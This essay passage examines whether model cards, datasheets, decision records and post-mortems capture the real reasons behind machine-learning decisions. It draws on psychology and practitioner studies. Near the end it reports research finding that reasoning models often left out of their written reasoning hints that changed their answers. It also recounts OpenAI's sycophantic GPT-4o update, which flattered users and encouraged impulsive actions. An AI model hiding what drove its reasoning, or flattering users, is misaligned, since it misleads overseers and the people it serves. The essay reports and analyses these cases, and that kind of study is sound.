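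The card's format doesn't seem to have kept participants from recording what they thought relevant. When the interviewer asked at the end whether they had left out anything relevant because it didn't fit the card, they all said no. Nunes concludes that they had chosen what was worth recording, and suggests that the culture of software design pays more attention to what systems should do than to what developers should avoid. Some participants may have forgotten a remark or thought it too minor to write down.

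The cards also obscured who had made the choices. Only one participant wrote in the first person. The others used the passive voice or made the model the subject, as in "The model will treat all clients equally". A rejected applicant could not tell from that sentence who had decided what equal treatment meant, or whom to ask about it.

The evidence that people left out their doubts is suggestive but limited. About a fifth of the labelled passages came from the cards, so if remarks about unethical choices had followed the same pattern, about two of the eleven would have come from the cards. One participant made six of the eleven remarks. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, a journal article based on eight such interviews, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) conclude only that designers "may have been selective" about what they recorded.

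The study also cannot show that the model card caused the reflection. It had no comparison group, half the participants had taken courses on related topics, and the researchers had given everyone a summary of ethical principles. Developers at a company would probably leave out more than these participants did, because admitting to a doubtful choice could embarrass their employer or lead to a lawsuit, and the participants faced neither risk.

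Of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing fidelity, because the conversation provides a second source to compare with the card. But people can also be wrong about their reasons when they speak freely.

### Honest people can be wrong about their reasons

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

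In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when someone later asked them for a brand of detergent. They explained their answer by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choice, so they infer a plausible cause. An outsider could make the same inference, and in several experiments people who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

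Later experiments found that people would even explain choices they hadn't made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and sometimes mentioned a feature that only that face had, such as earrings.

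Critics have questioned how much these results prove. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argue that the shoppers probably inspected the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair. If so, a shopper who said that the last pair had seemed best would be describing her judgement accurately, even though she didn't know why it had seemed best. The experiments also involve trivial choices and slight influences. A finance director who cites a funder's cap on defaults presumably knows that the cap matters. People are more likely to overlook influences such as the order in which they saw test results or the value that the software suggested first.

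Boyd met the same difficulty in her own study. When she asked participants what had made them notice an ethical issue, they struggled to answer and talked in general terms about what they had heard or already knew. Rewording the question didn't help. Her recordings were more informative because they captured what people were reading and saying at the time. She had based her method on the work of the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who hold that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while doing a task. This is a good argument for recording reasons as decisions are being made. It also suggests that a team should record what it looked at and discussed, since people can report that more reliably than they can explain what caused their decision.

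### Changing the criteria to fit the favourite

People may also give relevant and specific reasons that they adopted because these supported the option they already preferred. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) studied this in *Constructed Criteria* by asking participants to assess a male or female applicant for police chief. Some applicants had a lot of practical experience on the street, and others had more formal education. Participants changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to whichever qualities the man had, but they didn't rate the woman's strengths lower than the man's.

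In a second experiment, the job was a professorship in women's studies, and this time participants adjusted the criteria in favour of the woman. In the third, some participants had to commit to how important each criterion was before they learned the applicant's gender. The discrimination disappeared among those participants, which suggests that the flexible criteria had helped cause it.

Norton, Vandello and Darley had independently found a similar pattern in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004). Across six studies of hiring and college admissions, participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which supports the idea that people adjust their criteria to fit their preferences. The most important result for documentation is that committing to criteria removes the bias, but it comes from one experiment with few participants.

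Research on hiring bias also has a mixed record of replication. *Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues including Uhlmann, describes replication projects on several subjects, including gender discrimination in hiring, and warns that many, perhaps most, published findings are hard to replicate. *REVERSAL*, a post on the newsletter Unsafe Science, reports that three larger replications of a different and very influential study of hiring in science found bias against men, although the original had found bias against women. That study didn't test whether people change their criteria, and Uhlmann and Cohen found bias in both directions depending on the job. Still, the reversed result is a reason not to treat a single hiring experiment as settled.

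If the pattern holds for machine learning, it could easily produce misleading model cards. Suppose a team is choosing between two models. Model A is more accurate overall, and model B makes more equal errors across different groups of people. The team leader built A, and everyone wants to please her. The team releases A and writes on its card, "We prioritised overall accuracy over equal error rates, which meant 3 percentage points more false alarms for older users." If she had built B instead, the team would have written that it prioritised equal error rates and accepted lower accuracy. Either sentence would include the alternative and the trade-off, and the test results would support it. The team might even believe it. But if the team had recorded before the tests which measure would decide the matter, it couldn't have picked the measure afterwards to suit the leader's model.

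### Knowing in advance that someone will ask

A team may also reason differently if it knows that it will have to explain itself. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that the effect depends heavily on timing. When people know they will have to justify an opinion they have not yet formed, they often think more carefully and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. If they find out after they have committed themselves, they tend to defend what they have already decided.

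In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read evidence from a murder case, and the evidence they saw first tended to have too much influence on their verdict. This effect disappeared when participants knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgement, but it was not reduced when they learned this only afterwards.

People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they don't know the audience's opinion and believe that the audience wants accuracy, is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached the judgement than about the result.

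A model card that a team writes just before release meets few of these conditions, because the team has already made its choices and can guess what customers and journalists would like to read. An audit meets more of them if the internal auditor tells the team at the start that she will ask how it compared its options. The experiments therefore support audits like those Raji and colleagues propose, provided that the auditor arrives early and doesn't reveal which answer she wants.

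However, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability can also strengthen some biases. People who expect to justify themselves may give weight to irrelevant information, or prefer an option because it is easy to defend. A lender's team might choose the threshold that most other lenders use simply because nobody would criticise it for doing so, and few teams would put that reason in a model card.

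### How far this applies to teams

Together, the experiments suggest that criteria written before a choice should be better evidence of what influenced it than reasons written afterwards. A team that doesn't yet know which option the criteria will favour has less opportunity to tailor them to the option it prefers. The team's eventual decision can also contradict the criteria. If it promises to release the model with the most equal error rates and then releases another, readers know that something else influenced the decision.

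Most of these experiments tested individuals, many of them students, making choices with no consequences for themselves. Working in a team could help, because a colleague may challenge a weak reason and meetings leave messages and witnesses. It could also hurt, because members may go along with a manager, and the person who writes the card may not have attended the meeting. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) found that groups were sometimes more biased than individuals and sometimes less, depending on the kind of bias and how the group reached its decision.

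Medical research provides some evidence about teams whose careers are at stake. Researchers running a clinical trial now have to register in advance which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the institute's researchers didn't have to register an outcome, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. We would expect this drop if some earlier teams chose their measure of success after seeing the results, although other things also changed over the same period.

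Registration doesn't stop teams from changing their criteria. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the researchers' original plans, and sent the journals correction letters about 58 of them. This was possible because the plans had been recorded and dated in advance. A machine-learning team could easily keep a similar record by saving a dated note of its criteria before running the final tests. If it later changed the criteria for a good reason, it could add a note explaining why.

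An early note also has limits. Team members may already have a favourite when they write it, or may choose criteria vague enough to allow anything. The note may also record a rule without the motive behind it. The invented lender could write "defaults must stay below 4 percent" before testing any threshold, and then follow that rule exactly. The note would explain why the lender chose 15 percent over 20, but a reader might still assume the rule was meant to protect borrowers, when it came from the bank that funds the lender.

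### Reasons drafted by software

Many developers would be glad to have software write their documentation. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make creators think. Software can copy a test score from a project's files, but it often can't supply the reasons for a decision, because nobody has written them down where it can find them.

Earlier tools mostly documented only what was in the files. Bhat and colleagues describe Google's Model Card Toolkit as useful for reporting statistics from code but of little use for the sections on intentions, concerns and ethical deliberation, which people have to write. They also mention Themisto, which drafts descriptions of the code in a notebook but prompts the data scientist to write about the output. In their view, tools that generate documentation inevitably introduce errors and biases.

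Language models can fill in every section of a model card. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built CardGen, which finds relevant passages in a project's paper and code repository and uses a language model to write the card from them. They also collected more than 4,800 existing model cards and 1,400 dataset cards for research on the task. They found that the generated cards were more complete than human-written ones and scored better for objectivity and faithfulness.

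"Faithfulness" here means that the text agrees with the source documents. This test is useful because it catches fabricated facts, but a card can agree with a paper that gives a misleading reason, or none. For example, if the invented lender's public report attributed its threshold to concern for borrowers, a card that repeated this would be faithful in Liu and colleagues' sense but would still give the wrong reason.

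In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how well language models generate reasons. They took 100 software design problems from online discussions between developers and had five models produce arguments for the decisions. The models reproduced between 63 and 72 percent of the arguments that human experts had given, but only about 27 percent of the generated arguments matched one from an expert. The researchers judged about two-thirds of the extra arguments helpful and very few misleading.

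This is a good result for a team that is still deciding, since the models suggest sensible considerations that people missed. The same output would be much worse as a record of a past decision, because an argument that nobody considered at the time cannot have influenced it. A reader would struggle to pick out the arguments that mattered, because the others were mostly good too.

For example, an engineer at the invented lender asks a language model to explain the choice of threshold, and gives it the code and the results for 15 and 20 percent. The files show that the stricter threshold prevents 136 defaults but makes the lender refuse 664 people who would have repaid. They don't include the finance director's remark about the cap. The language model gives the kind of reason lenders usually publish, that the threshold protects people from debts they can't repay, and adds the correct figures.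 The engineer, who wasn't at the meeting, thinks the sentence sounds right and approves it.

The result would pass the test of substance, just as the team member's false sentence about unaffordable debts would. When people had to write such sentences themselves, the detail was at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the trade-off. A language model can supply the same detail in seconds without anyone having thought about it. It generates a plausible reason from a description of the situation, as the outsiders did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments.

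Drafting tools could avoid some of this. A tool with access to minutes and messages could quote the finance director, show the date of the remark, and leave the field blank if it found no reason. It could also interview the people who made the decision and record their answers verbatim, though those answers might still be wrong.

Sometimes the language model makes the choice itself, for example when it selects which data to exclude while writing code. Its explanation may be unreliable for much the same reason as a person's. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and identified the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so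 in 39 percent.

Those models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently. But the method would be valuable for documentation, because researchers can rerun a model without the suspected influence and see whether it makes the same choice. They can't test the lender's decision this way, because they can't repeat the meeting without the funder's cap.

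## What developers say about how documentation gets written

Researchers have asked developers how they write their documents and what they leave out. *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) draws on conversations with 24 practitioners at AI platform companies, large technology companies and consulting firms. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) covers 14 people on four teams at one large technology company. The researchers asked each person to answer a datasheet's 51 questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who share generative models (ones that produce text, images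 or speech) on sites such as Hugging Face, and on the public documents of nine of them.

The participants' admissions deserve some weight because they had little reason to make their documentation sound worse than it was, though the samples are small and people can be wrong about their own behaviour. Chang and Custis recruited only people whose jobs already involved documentation, and other teams probably document less.

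### Writing late, without the person who knows

One of Chang and Custis's participants called documentation "a nice-to-have but always an afterthought". By the time a team writes the documentation, the person who made the decisions may have left. A consultant described a former developer who "knows all about the model they developed, but nobody else knows". Another participant was trying to update the documentation for a model that had changed many times in a few months and whose owner had left the company. Large companies had this problem most often, because they were documenting old models.

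Even when everyone is still at the company, the person writing the documentation may not have made the choices it describes. Companies often have separate teams for collecting data, building the model and building the product. In Heger and colleagues' study, people who used finished datasets struggled with the questions about how the data had been collected, and people who collected data struggled with those about cleaning and labelling. Most left the answer blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one participant asked a colleague, and that was to confirm a single answer. One data scientist said the team relied on its data providers to be "going through the right process".

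Leaving these blanks is honest, but a reader can't tell whether someone on another team had a good reason or nobody had thought about it. Filling them in later is risky because people forget, and Winecoff and Bogen found that reconstructed answers can contain errors.

Reasons may also go out of date faster than facts. Software can update a test score whenever a model changes, but somebody has to rewrite the explanation by hand. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, uses the term "code–document drift" for the growing gap between a system and its documentation. If the invented lender moved its threshold to 20 percent, an automated model card would show the new figure at once, but the paragraph underneath might still explain why 15 percent was right. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the details most useful for managing risk may therefore be the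 most likely to be out of date.

### No reward for the work

"My job is to ship stuff," one participant in Heger and colleagues' study said. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Of the 11 datasheets that the researchers analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. Its writer spent five or six hours on it, while the others took between 30 minutes and three hours. Most people answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to explain. Asked why a dataset existed and what gap it filled, one wrote only that it was for training a particular model. Five people indicated that there was no task for which others should avoid using their data.

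Gebru and colleagues had reworded the datasheet questions to discourage short answers, but participants in this study still gave them. Heger and colleagues stress, though, that they were not evaluating datasheets. They gave participants every question at once, without the usual advice on when to answer each one, and ten of the 14 chose a dataset that kept changing, which the format was not designed for. The results show what busy people write when documentation is optional, as it is for most developers who publish a model card.

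Several participants thought they didn't need separate documentation because they had the code. One said that "the script should capture everything". A script records exactly what happened to the data and is less likely than a wiki page to be out of date, but it won't show why unless someone added a comment.

Chang and Custis heard similar complaints. Documentation did not count towards promotion, and engineers preferred building things. The chief technology officer of a start-up said the board would rather pay for another data scientist than a risk manager. Winecoff and Bogen add that the people who benefit most from a document are often not the ones who have to write it.

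Developers who did make an effort got little response from readers. One of Tang and colleagues' participants was on a team that had removed material from its training data when the owners objected, and had tried to get the model to produce offensive content. The team described this work in its model card. Users told the team that this was good, but that they "don't find it necessary". Another developer had never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. These developers had given an account of their work but lacked what Bovens calls a forum.

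### When the reason belongs to a client or a manager

Many companies hire outside firms to label their data. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) reports several weeks of fieldwork at two such firms, whose workers labelled images. The workers mostly applied categories that came from clients and managers, though critics often blame biased labels on the workers' own prejudices. Clients sometimes give their requirements only verbally, so there may be no written request to consult later. A worker asked to document the labels could describe the instructions accurately without knowing why the client wanted those categories.

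For this reason, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* recommends that labelling firms and their clients document the data together instead of leaving the task to the workers. It predicts that both will be reluctant, because the process takes time.

Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study in which the people working with the data recognised that racial identity is complicated, but could not stop their organisation from sorting people into categories that could not overlap. Business demands largely determined how the organisation documented its data, whatever the staff believed. A datasheet written by these employees might defend the categories well, but that defence would not be the reason the organisation used them.

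Clients can also discourage documentation. Some consultants in Chang and Custis's study had clients who asked for thorough records, but others had clients who told them not to prioritize documentation. Some consultants also felt unsure about telling a client what was ethical. If a consultant raises an ethical concern in conversation and the client overrules it, the project's documents may not mention it.

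### Choices made because they were easy

Tang and colleagues asked developers how they chose which properties of a model to test and report. One had tested his model for bias with FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by race, gender and age. He said it was "pretty easy to run the evaluation", and that other developers used it too, so people could compare models. He had not reported how often his model made things up, because he rarely saw companies publish such tests. Another developer said that if he had to choose something to evaluate, he would pick "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". He considered bias and toxicity far too hard to evaluate, although Tang and colleagues point out that researchers do measure them across cultures.

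A developer at a start-up admitted that it was probably possible to measure his models' biases and false statements, but his company had decided to focus on efficiency first because it sold small, fast models.

These answers are useful because they are specific and unflattering, and so probably true. They also show how a reader could misinterpret a card, by taking a table of FairFace results as a sign that the developers considered which harms mattered and decided that this test covered them. Even if the card had to explain the choice, the developer could truthfully write that FairFace is widely used and allows comparisons. The reader would not learn that he also chose it for convenience, or that this may have determined which risks went untested.

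Developers sometimes leave information out because they believe someone else will provide it. One developer saw no need to report gender bias in a model trained on public data, because anyone could examine the data, and thought others might already be doing so. Another developer's documentation told users to retest the model for their own purposes. This is sensible because performance varies between uses, but if each company in the chain leaves the work to the next, nobody explains the risk.

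### What developers leave out on purpose

Tang and colleagues' participants also described deliberate omissions. Some had copyrighted material in their training data, and they published the data's size but not the details that might reveal a violation. One worried that releasing a dataset would help competitors. At another developer's company, a vice president had to approve the publication of any dataset. A third, asked why his card contained so little about limitations, replied, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses".

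These developers held information back themselves, before any lawyer needed to intervene. None of them described company lawyers deleting awkward reasons from documents, which people often suspect. The developers mostly withheld facts, but leaving out a fact usually means leaving out the reason for it too. A developer who conceals that a dataset contains unlicensed books can hardly explain why the team thought using them was acceptable.

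Lawyers and other specialists sometimes improved the documents. One developer had consulted his company's legal advisers about possible misuse, and they told him about cases he had not considered. An ethics team helped with the section on risks for the model whose team had tried to provoke offensive content. The developer said this section was the only part "not written by developers". Tang and colleagues found that teams with such support published much more detailed assessments, including measured biases and results from attempts to make the model misbehave. The specialists had run some of those tests themselves, so they could describe them first-hand. They were less able to explain decisions that the developers had made months earlier.

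Fear of blame can also encourage people to write things down. One engineer in Heger and colleagues' study hoped that datasheets would protect colleagues from being "hauled up in front of a disciplinary committee" over a single mistake. A record made for this purpose should at least show that someone had permission to use the data. Most participants wanted to know whether they were allowed to use a dataset, and they seldom asked whether they should.

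### What has changed since 2022

Documentation seems to have become more routine. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In studies up to 2022, companies often had no documentation of this kind, and individuals who cared about it did the work informally. More recent studies describe standard procedures and staff whose jobs include documentation. Some companies keep internal databases of failures that users report. At a few, good documentation of model evaluations now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

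Those targets address the complaint about paperwork, though they may reward finishing documents rather than being candid in them. Deng and colleagues also found that teams still use different standards, are unsure who should write the documents and struggle to keep up with rapid changes to models. Some practitioners fear the work will become a compliance exercise. Most of the evidence of progress is self-reported, since 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

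*TechOps* (2025), which offers templates for the technical file that the EU's AI Act requires, reports that many practitioners did not know about the requirement, especially those without legal training. Legal and technical experts also had very different ideas about why certain things needed documenting. An engineer who doesn't know that a regulator will want the reason for a design choice is unlikely to record that reason when making the choice.

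Chang and Custis's participants had found some remedies. Several companies refused to review a product for launch until its documentation was ready, or listed writing it as a task in the project plan. One company ran its meetings around written documents, which gave people a reason to prepare them carefully. On another team, analysts wrote the requirements, developers implemented them and testers checked the result, so each person noticed if the previous one had written something unclear.

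Taking notes during a project was the simplest and most promising way to record reasons. Many participants kept rough notes throughout and tidied them up at the end of each stage. One consultant put every important setting and measurement into a file as the work went on. Such a file includes reasons only if someone thinks to add them, but those reasons are written down around the time of the decision, usually by the person who made it.

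### Forty years of recording reasons in software

Software engineers tried to record the reasons for their designs, which they call design rationale, long before anyone proposed a model card. Many of their methods build on the issue-based information system (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed in 1970 for debates about planning and policy. In IBIS, people write down a question (an issue), the possible answers (positions), and the arguments for and against each answer.

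For the invented lender, the issue would be how high a predicted chance of default to accept, and the positions would be 20 percent and 15 percent. Someone would record the funder's cap as an argument for 15 percent, and the refusal of more people who would have repaid as an argument against it. Unlike most machine-learning templates, the format requires a rejected option and its advantages. Notes taken during the meeting will probably also include the finance director's remark.

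Conklin and Burgess-Yakemovic (1991), in *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale*, described a long trial of this method on a commercial software project at NCR, a maker of cash registers and computers. The team recorded its issues as indented text, without special software. When people later transferred the notes to a graphical tool, they discovered several mistakes in the design. The team estimated that finding these early had saved several times what the transfer cost. It is encouraging that the record benefited the project itself, but this was one project, Burgess-Yakemovic worked for NCR, and the savings were an estimate.

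The method never became common, largely because of the effort it takes. In *Argumentation-Based Design Rationale*, Buckingham Shum and Hammond (1994) reviewed the evidence and questioned whether the benefits justified the effort for designers, who have to sort their thoughts into the right categories while they are still thinking. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall (1999) argued that people resist systems that make them structure their ideas too early. A designer may sense that an option is wrong before being able to explain why.

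Jonathan Grudin raised an economic objection to design capture in *Evaluating Opportunities for Design Capture* (1996). Many software projects never produce a finished product, so nobody will use their records. The time spent on recording might even cause a project to fail. When a project succeeds, most of the benefits go to whoever maintains the software later.

Winecoff and Bogen found the same split between writers and readers in machine learning, and it is wider for ethical choices. A company has some interest in helping the engineers who will maintain its software, because it employs them. A lender has less reason to help the loan applicants it refused, who don't work for it and may use the record to sue. If companies recorded too little design rationale even for their own benefit, we should expect them to record still less for critics unless someone requires it.

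*A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Antony Tang, Babar and colleagues, 2006) received usable answers from 81 practitioners. The respondents considered it important to document the reasons for design decisions and often relied on such reasons when choosing between designs, but they also reported barriers to writing them down.

### Short decision records

The format that many software teams use today is much lighter. Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). It is a text file of one or two pages about a single important decision, which the team stores alongside its code. The invented lender could write one like this:

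| Section | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| Title | Refuse loans above a 15 percent predicted chance of default |
| Status | Accepted |
| Context | Our funder caps defaults at 4 percent of loans. In tests, a 20 percent threshold led to 5 percent defaults and a 15 percent threshold to about 3.5 percent. |
| Decision | We will refuse applicants whose predicted chance of default exceeds 15 percent. |
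| Consequences | We will stay under the cap. We will also refuse 664 more applicants per 10,000 who would have repaid. |

Nygard's instructions work surprisingly well for accountability. The context should cover political and social pressures as well as technical ones, so the funder's cap belongs there. The decision should be a full sentence in the active voice, beginning "We will", whereas the model cards in Nunes's study mostly didn't show who had made the choices. The consequences should include the bad ones. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded instead of deleting it.

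The original format has no separate section for rejected options and no field for the names of the people who decided. Some later versions, such as the widely used MADR template, include both. A team using any of these formats can still leave the cap out of the context section.

In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub and found that few projects used these records, although the number was rising every year. About half of the projects that did had only one to five records, which suggests that many teams tried the idea and dropped it. Companies may keep better records in their private files.

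### The case for a tidied account

David Parnas and Paul Clements gave a well-known defence of documenting a design afterwards, and making the process look neater than it was, in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986). They thought designers never follow the ideal process, which is to establish what the software must do and then derive each decision from the one before. Clients don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge only during the work, and people make mistakes. Designers also start with favourite ideas, and employers press them to reuse software from other projects.

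Parnas and Clements recommended following the ideal process as closely as possible and then writing the documents it would have produced. When the team learns something new, it corrects the earlier documents as if it had known all along. They compared this with mathematics, where people publish a clean proof and leave out the failed attempts. A reader who wants to understand a theorem, or maintain a program, needs the logic of the finished product, and its history would only slow them down.

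They made a point of recording each option they had rejected, why they had considered it and why they had turned it down. A document written this way would contain more of a rationale than almost any model card, and would also help a court or regulator that wanted to know only whether a design was defensible.

Accountability often depends on the history of a decision too. Suppose the invented lender adopted the 15 percent threshold in March without testing it, and discovered only in June how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. In July, the team writes a tidied account that lists those refusals as a drawback of the threshold. An engineer who takes over the system gets what she needs. But a regulator reading the same page would conclude that the lender had weighed this drawback before it refused anyone, when it hadn't known about it for three months. That mistake could also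 hurt the lender, because a court might treat the harm to applicants refused in April as deliberate.

The comparison with mathematics fails here because a proof is valid however its author found it, whereas whether a lender was careless depends on what it knew and when. Tidying also tends to remove the influences that a forum would most want to hear about. Parnas and Clements blamed favourite ideas and pressure from employers for making real design irrational, and an account of an ideal process would omit both.

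A team can publish the tidied account for people who need to understand the system and keep the dated notes with it for anyone who needs to know what happened. Version control already preserves old versions of each file, so keeping the notes takes little extra work. The larger burdens are writing them and perhaps having to hand them over in a lawsuit.

### Running records of model training

Some machine-learning teams keep such notes, and a few have published them. When Meta released its language model OPT-175B in May 2022, it also published a logbook of more than 100 pages that its engineers had kept during training. They took turns watching the system and wrote down what had gone wrong and what they had changed in response. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper about the model, reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. When training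 became unstable, the team went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The engineers also tried a different training method and abandoned it.

The engineers wrote this record as they worked, before they knew whether the model would succeed, and it includes the alternatives that failed. They had an incentive to keep it that writers of other documentation lack, because they needed it themselves. Whoever came on duty next had to know what the last person had tried.

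But the logbook is almost entirely technical, so readers have to go to the paper for the ethically significant choices. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model readily produces toxic language, and explain that they did not apply the known remedies because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They gave researchers access to the full model on request, for non-commercial use, and said the technology was not ready for commercial products. These reasons are specific and better than those in most model cards, but the finished paper doesn't show who raised the toxicity problem, when, or whether anyone disagreed.

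Marin, an open project led by researchers at Stanford University, goes further by having contributors describe each experiment on a public GitHub page before running it. Anyone can comment, and the contributors later add the results. The project also publishes retrospectives on its main models. The one for its first large model, released in 2025, explains how the team kept changing the plan during training. For example, the team switched chips partway through because different ones had become available, and increased the amount of data processed at each step, details that a tidied account would probably have left out. The retrospective for a later, larger model also describes mistakes, including test questions that had got into the training data.

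Because Marin's pages are dated and public, a reader can compare a retrospective with what contributors wrote at the time. Hardly any other developer offers such a good way to check whether a retrospective is faithful. But these records also deal mainly with technical decisions, such as those about training stability, the data mixture and test scores. The retrospectives discuss the choice of data chiefly as a way to improve performance, though it may affect whose language a model handles well.

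Feedback may partly explain the difference. A bad learning rate can ruin a training run within hours, and the engineer on duty has to explain it to the next one. An unfair exclusion from the data causes no crash, and the people it harms may never find out. Tang and colleagues did interview a developer whose team had recorded decisions of this second kind. The team had assigned people to work on languages with little available data, and it documented both that effort and the language families it still covered poorly. It also documented the model's environmental effects systematically, because looking after them was one member's job.

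## Post-mortems that AI companies write about themselves

Few developers publish notes as they work, so outsiders often learn how a company made a decision only after it has gone badly and the company has written a post-mortem. By then the company has usually admitted that something went wrong, so some post-mortems are more candid than any release document. AI companies took the format from the engineers who run large websites and online services, and those engineers had good reasons for leaving certain things out of their post-mortems.

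### Why post-mortems name no culprits

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in a 2016 book about running online services, describes the usual format. A post-mortem covers the incident's impact, its causes, what people did to limit the damage, and the planned changes. Senior engineers then review the draft to check whether the team collected the important data, assessed the full impact, traced the causes deeply enough, and gave the repairs the right priority.

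Google wants post-mortems to be blameless. Writers look for causes without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour, and assume that everyone meant well and "did the right thing with the information they had". The idea comes from healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill people. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) note in *Postmortem Action Items* that Google recommended that other organisations adopt it.

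The main argument for the format is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and a company can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about. At one of Google's weekly staff meetings, an engineer described how his new release had taken down an important service for four minutes before he reversed it. Colleagues gave him two small bonuses, and the audience, which included the company's founders, applauded. Google credits this culture with reducing outages but gives no figures.

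Assuming good faith also helps counter hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after the fact, that an outcome was easier to predict than it was. After a failure, a single message raising a concern looks like an obvious warning, even if it arrived among hundreds of others about problems that never happened. A writer who has to assume that colleagues acted sensibly will pay more attention to what they knew at the time.

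But the same assumption can leave out what a regulator or court most needs to know, which is whether somebody knew about the danger and accepted it. If everyone did the right thing with the information they had, a bad decision must have come from missing information, so the writer has no reason to ask. None of Google's review questions is about why anyone made a choice.

Suppose again that the invented lender adopted its threshold in March without testing it, and found out in June how many good borrowers it was refusing. In a blameless post-mortem, the company might write that its launch process didn't include a test for this and that it will add one. Both statements could be true even if a data scientist had proposed the test in March and the finance director had refused to wait for it. If the director can overrule the data scientist again, adding the test to the process may not achieve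 much. So leaving out the reason can make a post-mortem less useful to the company as well as to outsiders.

A post-mortem can leave out names and still give reasons. The lender could write that a manager decided against a two-week delay because the funder was waiting. In a small company, though, everyone would know which manager that was, so a writer who wants to protect people may leave out the reason too.

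Google wrote its post-mortem rules mainly for internal documents. When a company publishes a post-mortem, the rule that protects an engineer from her manager's blame also protects the company, which has far more power than the engineer, from its customers' blame.

### How OpenAI explained a sycophantic chatbot

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one bad decision. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a short explanation that week. On 2 May it published a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

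OpenAI's models learn from reward signals, which are scores that determine which kinds of answer training encourages. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

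That explains why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI also explains why it decided to release the model, which companies do much less often. Before the launch, automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some thought it "felt" slightly off. No test at this stage measured sycophancy, because OpenAI had not yet made its research on related problems part of the launch process.

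OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The company calls this "the wrong call" and writes that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

This account clearly passes the test of presence. On substance, the quoted reason alone would fit almost any launch. The rest of the account makes it specific by describing the alternative, the evidence for each option, and the company's decision to trust its measurements over the judgement of experienced staff.

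OpenAI leaves out important details, including how much users' ratings improved, how many testers had doubts, what those testers wrote, and who made the decision. The account uses "we" throughout, and its listed author is OpenAI. The "we" does at least show that the company was responsible for the choice, which most of the model cards in Nunes's study did not show.

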